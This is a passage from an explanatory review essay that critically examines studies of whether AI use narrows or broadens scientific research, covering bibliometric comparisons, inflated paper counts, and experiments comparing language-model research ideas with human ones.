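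The study also measured follow-on engagement, which is how often papers that cite the same work also cite each other. Among n such papers there are n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, and in each pair the later paper could cite the earlier one. Engagement is the share of these possible citations that occur. With 10 citing papers there are 45 pairs, so 9 citations give an engagement of 20 per cent. Engagement was 22 per cent lower for papers that cite AI work, which in this example would mean 7 citations instead of 9.

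Hao and colleagues interpret this low engagement as a sign of "lonely crowds", in which many scientists gather around the same popular work without building on each other's. But their data also suggest a more favourable reading. An AI paper and the papers that cite it cover about 3.5 per cent more topical ground than a non-AI paper and its citing papers. A chemist and a cardiologist who cite the same image-recognition method have no reason to cite each other, and their low engagement just shows that the method is useful in different fields.

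The evidence that "lonely crowds" duplicate work is weaker. Hao and colleagues sampled 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same earlier work. The closest pairs in which neither paper cited the other were much closer in topic than the closest pairs in which one did, which could mean that scientists were unknowingly duplicating each other's work. However, the sample contained about ten times as many pairs without such a citation, so the smallest distance among them would usually be smaller by chance alone.

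### Narrower papers, wider science

The larger problem is that Hao and colleagues compare AI papers with other papers, rather than science with AI to science without it. To see why this matters, suppose all possible topics lie on a line, and before AI, scientists study everything from 0 to 10.

| | Non-AI papers | AI papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 to 10 | None | 0 to 10 |
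| AI opens new topics | 0 to 10 | 9 to 14 | 0 to 14 |
| AI draws scientists away from old topics | 0 to 8 | 3 to 7 | 0 to 8 |

In both cases with AI, the AI papers cover half as wide a range of topics as the non-AI papers. But the range covered by science as a whole has grown by 40 per cent in one case and shrunk by 20 per cent in the other. Comparing equal-sized samples of AI and non-AI papers cannot show which case has occurred.

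Because AI papers are under 1 per cent of the total, any large contraction of science would have to come from scientists abandoning topics in order to use AI, or from AI's influence on people who don't use it, but Hao and colleagues' comparison measures neither effect. They acknowledge in their discussion that they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage" between AI adoption and scientific impact. The same caution should apply to breadth, but their abstract states that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics.

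Several other features of the comparison would make AI papers look narrower even if AI had no effect on what people study:

- **A shared method.** Papers that have any method in common probably resemble each other more than papers drawn from the rest of science. A thousand papers that use electron microscopes might also be narrower than a thousand others. Comparing AI with other widely used methods would be a fairer test.
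- **A shared vocabulary.** SPECTER reads abstracts, and AI papers tend to contain phrases such as "neural network". Two papers on unrelated diseases may therefore end up closer together because their authors used the same software.
- **Different dates.** AI papers are mostly recent, while the other papers span 45 years of changing topics. Hao and colleagues do report similar patterns in the latest period, which makes this less of a worry.

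AI can broaden the range of topics in the non-AI papers used for comparison. Hill and Stein found more research on little-known proteins after AlphaFold's release, and most of the increase was in papers that don't cite AlphaFold. A classifier based on abstracts would probably count those papers as non-AI.

The study gives good evidence that AI papers cluster where data are plentiful, but much weaker evidence that AI has narrowed science.

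### What other large studies found

Castro-Torres and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with a different measure. They used a language model to classify the methods in the abstracts of 227 million works in 46 fields, including the social sciences and humanities. In most fields, the share of works on the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher among AI works than among other works. They found no such gap between works that reported non-AI methods and works that reported no method, so sharing a method doesn't seem to be enough to cause the concentration. But the non-AI category combines many different methods, and works using a single popular one could still be as concentrated as AI works.

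*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine, over time. This comes closer to testing whether science as a whole has changed. Between 2022 and 2025, the average number of fields in which a scientist published each year rose from 2.3 to 2.8, about 16 per cent above the earlier trend. The share of scientists who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4 to 35.5 per cent. In the major fields, papers also became less concentrated in a few topics.

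This widening began just as large language models became popular, but many other things changed after 2022, including research funding and habits of collaboration after the pandemic. The way scientists were selected may also have contributed. The sample includes only people with at least three papers between 2023 and 2025, so it favours those who were productive in the years when breadth increased, and people who write more papers usually appear in more fields. Zheng and colleagues still found an increase after adjusting for the number of papers, but the adjustment may not fully remove this bias.

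Zheng and colleagues also estimated how much each scientist used AI for writing, based on the language of their papers. Heavy users already worked in more fields than light users before 2023, and the gap then grew. The researchers call this "selection-plus-reinforcement", meaning that adventurous scientists were more likely to adopt the tools and may then have become more adventurous. This is direct evidence that adopters differed from other scientists before they adopted AI. It also suggests that a simple comparison of users and non-users can be biased in AI's favour, because here it would have credited AI with breadth that was already there.

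### Novel combinations and crowded topics

Other studies measure how unusual each paper is, rather than how widely a group of papers is spread across topics. They usually follow Weitzman's idea that new knowledge combines old knowledge, and check whether a paper cites journals that rarely appear together in reference lists.

In an early study, *Deep Learning in Science*, Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020) found that health-science papers using deep learning made fewer novel combinations than other papers. The deep-learning papers received more citations on average, but their citation counts also varied more, as one would expect of risky research. Bianchini and colleagues concluded that scientists were using deep learning mainly to cope with the growth of knowledge within their own subjects, not to connect different ones. *Research Policy* published a later version in 2022 as *Artificial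 intelligence in science*.

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) studied 1.13 million papers from all fields, published between 2004 and 2024, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. After adjusting for field, year, team size and number of references, they found that AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for unusual combinations. AI papers were also 8.9 percentage points more likely to be among the most cited tenth within three years.

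Ding and colleagues warn that the novelty result may be partly, or even largely, mechanical. A biologist who uses a computer-vision program will cite both biology and computer science, and that pairing is unusual in biology even if the biological question is routine. Their figures support this suspicion. The table shows the share of papers in each group before adjustment.

| | Top tenth for unusual combinations | Introduces a new phrase that others reuse |
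|---|---|---|
| Non-AI papers | 9.6% | 22.4% |
| AI papers that apply an existing model | 27.0% | 17.9% |
| AI papers that adapt a model to the problem | 17.0% | 23.4% |

Papers that apply ready-made AI have by far the most unusual reference lists but are the least likely to introduce a new term. After the adjustments, this disadvantage becomes an advantage of 2.3 points, compared with 10.2 points for papers that adapt a model. Adapting AI to a problem seems to involve more new thinking than applying it. However, a new term is only a rough sign of a new idea, and some of the terms may just name new models.

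The studies by Bianchini and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues could both be right, because they cover different fields and years, and one considers only deep learning. Ding and colleagues' result is also compatible with that of Hao and colleagues, because individual papers can become more unusual while the papers as a group cover a narrower range of topics. For example, if a hundred laboratories each applied neural networks to images of the same kind of tumour, every paper would look novel because it combined oncology with computer science, but together the papers would cover one topic.

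### Why more papers need not mean more discoveries

Paper counts are the easiest measure of scientific output, but language models have made them much less reliable. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The study searched each abstract for word patterns typical of a language model and treated an author's first paper with those patterns as the start of their use. It then compared changes in these adopters' output with changes in the output of similar non-adopters.

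Output rose by 36 per cent on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53 per cent on bioRxiv (biology) and 60 per cent on SSRN (mainly social science). The gains ranged from 24 to 89 per cent depending on field and background. They were largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, probably because writing in English had taken them the most time.

These increases are far smaller than the threefold gap that Hao and colleagues report. The two studies concern different uses of AI, but one would expect a much smaller estimate from comparing scientists with their own past than from comparing them with other scientists. Even the smaller figures may be too high, because Kusumegi and colleagues can detect adoption only when someone posts a paper, so a scientist who happens to enter a productive period is more likely to be counted as an adopter then. They acknowledge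 this and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the increases.

Even if the increase is real, it could greatly overstate the gain in knowledge, because faster writing makes it worthwhile to divide the same research into more papers. Imagine that a project takes 100 days of research and each paper takes 25 days to write. A scientist who writes two papers per project needs 150 days for each project, and so completes four projects and eight papers in 600 days. If a language model cuts the writing time to 5 days per paper and the scientist now writes four papers per project, each project takes 120 days. In 600 days the scientist then completes five projects and 20 papers, which is 25 per cent more research but 150 per cent more papers.

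More papers also create more work for the people who judge them. Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system* repeats a comparison of AI for science to adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. Peer review is one such bottleneck, and Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI has made it harder. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference among papers written without a language model, but a lower chance among papers written with one. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Editors can no longer use polished writing as a rough sign of careful work.

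The same study offers some evidence that language models don't send everyone to the same famous papers. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, visitors who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26 per cent more often, relative to visitors from Google. They also opened newer and less cited papers. Authors who adopted language models changed their reference lists slightly in the same direction. The works they cited were on average about four and a half months newer and had 2 per cent less citation impact. Reading more widely makes it easier for scientists to choose a wider range of questions, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

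Citations are an imperfect measure of discovery because they also reflect fashion. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that in nearly every field, AI papers were more likely than others to be cited within three years. They were also more likely to be retracted in every social science and almost all of the health sciences. Dentistry had one of the smallest gaps in the health sciences, with 0.92 retractions per 1,000 AI papers and 0.44 per 1,000 others.

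## Research ideas written by language models

Published papers reflect both what AI can do and how scientists choose to use it. Several groups have looked at AI's contribution more directly by asking language models for research ideas and comparing them with people's.

### Better single ideas, less variety

In 2024, Doshi and Hauser gave some short-story writers ideas from a language model. Readers rated their stories as more creative on average than those of unaided writers, but the stories were also more alike. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) lists this among several experiments with the same pattern. In 2025, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reported a similar loss of variety in brainstorming with ChatGPT. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reanalyzes five datasets. In each, ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less varied than human ideas, though the difference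 ranged from small to very large.

In 2024, Si and colleagues recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write research ideas or review them blind. The reviewers judged the AI ideas more novel than the experts' ideas and slightly less feasible. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. When reviewers scored the finished projects, scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, and the AI ideas no longer scored higher. In terms of the ranked list of candidates, reviewers had overestimated the chance of success, especially for the AI ideas.

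### 219,655 ideas compared with human papers

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) looked at whole sets of ideas. They divided the scientific literature into 155 research areas in 12 fields and drew 11,520 groups of five related papers published between 2020 and 2025. They gave each group to AI research agents, which are programs that use a language model to work on a task over several steps, and told the agents to propose something new.

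The study used five agent frameworks. One was a single prompt. In the other four, the model criticised its own ideas, planned in stages, played both a postdoc and a PhD student in conversation, or ran a tournament between hypotheses. These four could also search for other papers, but only those already available when the starting papers came out.

Tang and Yang converted every idea and paper into coordinates, much as Hao and colleagues did, and made four comparisons:

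- **Topic breadth** is the average distance between pairs of ideas in the same research area. The human comparison is the starting papers.
- **Distance from the starting literature** runs from an idea to the average position of its five starting papers. The comparison is later human papers that cite at least one of the five.
- **Match with later research** is the share of the next year's most common keywords in a field (the top 10 per cent) that appear somewhere in the ideas.
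- **Impact region** is the average citation score of the 20 human papers closest to an idea.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 | −7.5% |
| Distance from starting literature | 0.322 | 0.410 | −21% |
| Match with later research | 28.5% | 36.5% | −22% |
| Impact region | 0.387 | 0.492 | −21% |

AI ideas were less spread out in every field except mathematics. The gap in breadth is real but fairly small.

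The distance result is partly due to how the comparison was set up, because the AI worked from all five starting papers, while a human paper had to cite only one of them, perhaps just for a statistical method. The result also depended heavily on the framework. Ideas from the single prompt were 35 per cent closer to the starting papers than human work was, but ideas from the postdoc-and-student framework were only about 7 per cent closer.

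The impact result is the weakest of the four. The scores are logarithms, so a gap of 0.105 means about 10 per cent fewer citations, not 21 per cent. In the main comparison, Tang and Yang also score the human papers by their own citations but the AI ideas by their neighbours' citations. Neighbours' citations explain less than 3 per cent of the variation in a paper's own citations. The overall AI score of 0.387 is also lower than all five frameworks' scores, which range from 0.411 to 0.427, and Tang and Yang don't explain why.

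A more general problem with using published papers as the standard is that they have usually survived experiments and peer review, while nobody had tried the AI ideas. Si and colleagues avoided this by comparing AI ideas with ideas proposed by human researchers.

Tang and Yang also asked a language model what was new in each idea. About 90 per cent of the ideas contained a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5 per cent contained a new question. This fits Gans's assumption that AI is better at filling gaps in existing knowledge than at going beyond it. However, there is no matching figure for human papers, many of which also apply a new method to an old question.

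### Which models, and how new

Four fairly small open-weight models (Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Hermes 4 and a Qwen3 model) accounted for 99 per cent of the runs. The only large commercial model, GPT-5.4, accounted for 2,400 of the 232,800 runs, all based on papers published in 2022. Its ideas had 11 per cent less topic breadth than human papers, a bigger gap than for any of the small models, but they showed no gap in impact. A stronger model may therefore choose better areas but still cover fewer of them, though one model tested on one year's papers is weak evidence.

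Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tested newer models in November. Four of the six models were released between July and September 2026, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but none is among the strongest models of late 2026. Using only literature from before 2026, the models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computing. An AI judge then checked how often the proposals matched papers that people published in 2026. The proposals matched the human papers only 18 per cent as often as those papers matched each other. They matched on problems and motivations far more often than on solutions.

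Zhong and colleagues treat a low match with human ideas as a lack of "research taste". That seems doubtful, because the oldest model, Llama 4 Scout, matched more human ideas than the others but got by far the worst ratings from human reviewers.

The ratings are more informative. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half human papers, without being told which was which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored 4 points lower than the human papers for presentation and 20 points lower for expected success. That agrees with what happened when people carried out the ideas in Si and colleagues' study. But the reviewers labelled 86 per cent of the AI proposals as AI-written, so the review was hardly blind. The best-rated model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 47 overall, against 49 for the human papers.

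It is hard to say how far these findings apply to the best current models. No one would have predicted OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture from a study based mostly on small models.

### Scientists rate hypotheses about their own work

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test with human judges, reported in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI hypotheses about their own research. An AI model first extracted the puzzle, the background and the scientists' hypotheses from each preprint. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Each participant rated five of these on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them.

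Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. They knew that AI had written the hypotheses and didn't rate any human ones for comparison, so the ratings can't show whose ideas were better.

The first of the two findings in the title concerns null hypotheses, which predict that something has no effect. Authors proposed one in only 0.8 per cent of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6 per cent of the papers where the authors proposed one, no model did. This is a loss, because a null hypothesis can save other researchers from a dead end, but it affects fewer than one paper in a hundred.

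The second finding, which probably matters more, is that AI judges rarely reject an idea. Scientists rated weak hypotheses harshly, while AI judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. The correlation between the judges' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. On a nine-point scale, DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. A laboratory that used such a judge to choose among AI ideas would be too optimistic about all of them.

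The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their existing work, and they gave a hypothesis's probability of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty. Even if AI offers a wide range of ideas, science could therefore still narrow because people choose the familiar ones.

### Is the narrowness in the model or in the way people use it?

The answer seems to differ between the subject of an idea and the kind of idea it is.

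How narrow a range of subjects language models propose depends heavily on how they are used. Zhong and colleagues scored how much of each proposal was absent from similar proposals. In machine-learning systems, one of their four areas, K2 Horizon scored 49 out of 100 when 300 copies were told only the name of the field. The score rose to 83 when each copy was given a topic, and to 85, the same as for human papers, when copies could also read each other's earlier proposals. The comparison slightly favours the AI because there were 5,188 human papers, and papers in a larger set usually have closer matches. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's score rose from 17 to 53. Much of the sameness came from giving every copy the same instructions.

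The kind of idea that models propose is harder to change. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified a few earlier papers behind each of 11,683 published papers, gave those earlier papers to nine language models and asked for a new idea. Between 47 and 64 per cent of the AI ideas started from the need to connect separate bodies of work, the kind of combination Weitzman described, compared with only 12 per cent of the human ideas. People were more likely to replace one faulty part of a method or separate two things that others had confused.

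Rewording the prompt hardly changed this, and in a test of two models, giving them summaries of the full papers made their ideas slightly less like human ones. Letting the models reason at length narrowed their ideas further. For one small model, Qwen3-8B, reasoning raised the share of connecting ideas from 50 to 71 per cent.

That conflicts with Bao and colleagues, who found that hypotheses from reasoning models were as varied as the authors' own, while those from ordinary chat models clustered together. But the two studies measure different things, since a set of hypotheses can cover many mechanisms even if each one connects two of them. Chen and colleagues also switched reasoning on and off in the same model, which better isolates the effect of reasoning, but they tested only two models.

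*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) found gaps in AI's range of ideas across 66 models, and suggests that these gaps contain good human ideas as well as poor ones. Having AI work with a person did not close the gaps.

### Training for originality

Training might change the kind of idea a model proposes, even if prompts don't. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to write research proposals. "Night science" is an existing term for the loose, intuitive side of research. At each step, the model chose whether to search the literature, stage a debate, challenge an assumption or write. For the first three, it also chose how adventurous to be. For example, a search could stay on the topic or go to a distant field. The training rewarded final proposals that were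 feasible, relevant and unlike earlier work.

The test used the titles of 491 American research grants. GPT-5.1 reconstructed a plausible proposal for each grant from its records and later papers. An AI judge preferred the untrained 8-billion-parameter model's proposal to this reconstruction for originality 2.5 per cent of the time, and the trained model's 56 per cent of the time. When the model controlled only the randomness of its word choices, with the same reward, the judge preferred its proposal 20 per cent of the time.

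Training also widened the range of ideas. The model's proposals were spread over the equivalent of 6.6 of the seven types of research defined by Chen and colleagues, up from 5.2 before training. When Kargupta and colleagues also rewarded exploration at each step, originality rose to 62 per cent but the spread fell to 6.0 types. Training that makes each idea more original can therefore make the ideas as a group less varied.

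The result on spread is probably more trustworthy, since sorting proposals into types is easier than judging their originality. However, some proposals contained weak or unverifiable claims, and nobody carried the proposals out, which is a serious gap given what Si and colleagues found.

In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023), Sourati and Evans modelled which scientists knew about which subjects, as well as the content of papers. This made their predictions of future discoveries much more accurate, because a connection between two subjects is more likely to be found if somebody knows both. They then used the model to look for promising hypotheses that few scientists were in a position to think of, which they called "alien". An AI of this kind would contribute most where people are least likely to look. Its hypotheses are hard to check, because ideas that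 nobody would otherwise pursue for decades have no human track record.

### A thousand researchers with one model

Suppose ten researchers each have a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem with their own idea. If the ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 65 per cent. Now suppose they instead use ideas from a language model, each with a 15 per cent chance of working. Each researcher's chance of success rises by half, and an experiment on individuals would show a large gain. But if the model gives all ten the same idea, and success depends on the idea and not on who tries it, the group's chance falls to 15 per cent. The group gains from AI only if the model provides at least seven different ideas.

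The overlap is also easy to miss in a small trial. Suppose the model draws at random from 200 equally likely ideas, while people draw from 2,000. The table gives the expected number of different ideas.

| Researchers | Using the model | Using their own ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 79 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 199 | 787 |

A thousand researchers who use the model have a quarter as many distinct ideas between them as a thousand who don't, although each still has one that looks fresh. With ten researchers, there is almost no difference. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) uses Messeri and Crockett's phrase "illusion of exploratory breadth" to describe scientists' belief that they are exploring everything when their tools have narrowed the options.

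This example assumes the worst case, in which everyone asks the same question. Scientists bring their own data and puzzles, and Tang and Yang, who used many different starting papers, found a much smaller gap of 7.5 per cent. Using several models makes the ideas somewhat more varied. In the same study, the average distance between two ideas was 0.550 if they came from one model and 0.570 if they came from different ones, compared with 0.599 for human papers. Different starting points probably help more than different models.

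Another option is to coordinate the ideas suggested to a group of researchers. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) describes DivAlign, a system that generates candidate ideas for each researcher and then chooses among them so that the group's ideas don't all converge.

In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) imagine markets in which AI agents and people trade ideas, data and laboratory time, with "diversity objectives" that direct resources to research outside the consensus. They also propose public computing reserves for basic research, partly funded by a small levy on commercial discoveries. They describe these ideas briefly, without a formula or a test, and recognise that funders would still have to stop unpromising projects.

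A rule that rewards ideas for being unusual could be difficult to use, because it will also reward bad ones. In the review by Zhong and colleagues, AI proposals that matched no human paper scored 47 for expected success, compared with 54 for proposals that matched one. The rule would need a good judge to pick out the unusual ideas worth pursuing, and ordinary AI judges did badly in the audit. Bao and colleagues had more success with a model trained on the scientists' own ratings. In 69 per cent of pairs, it picked the hypothesis that a biologist had rated more novel.
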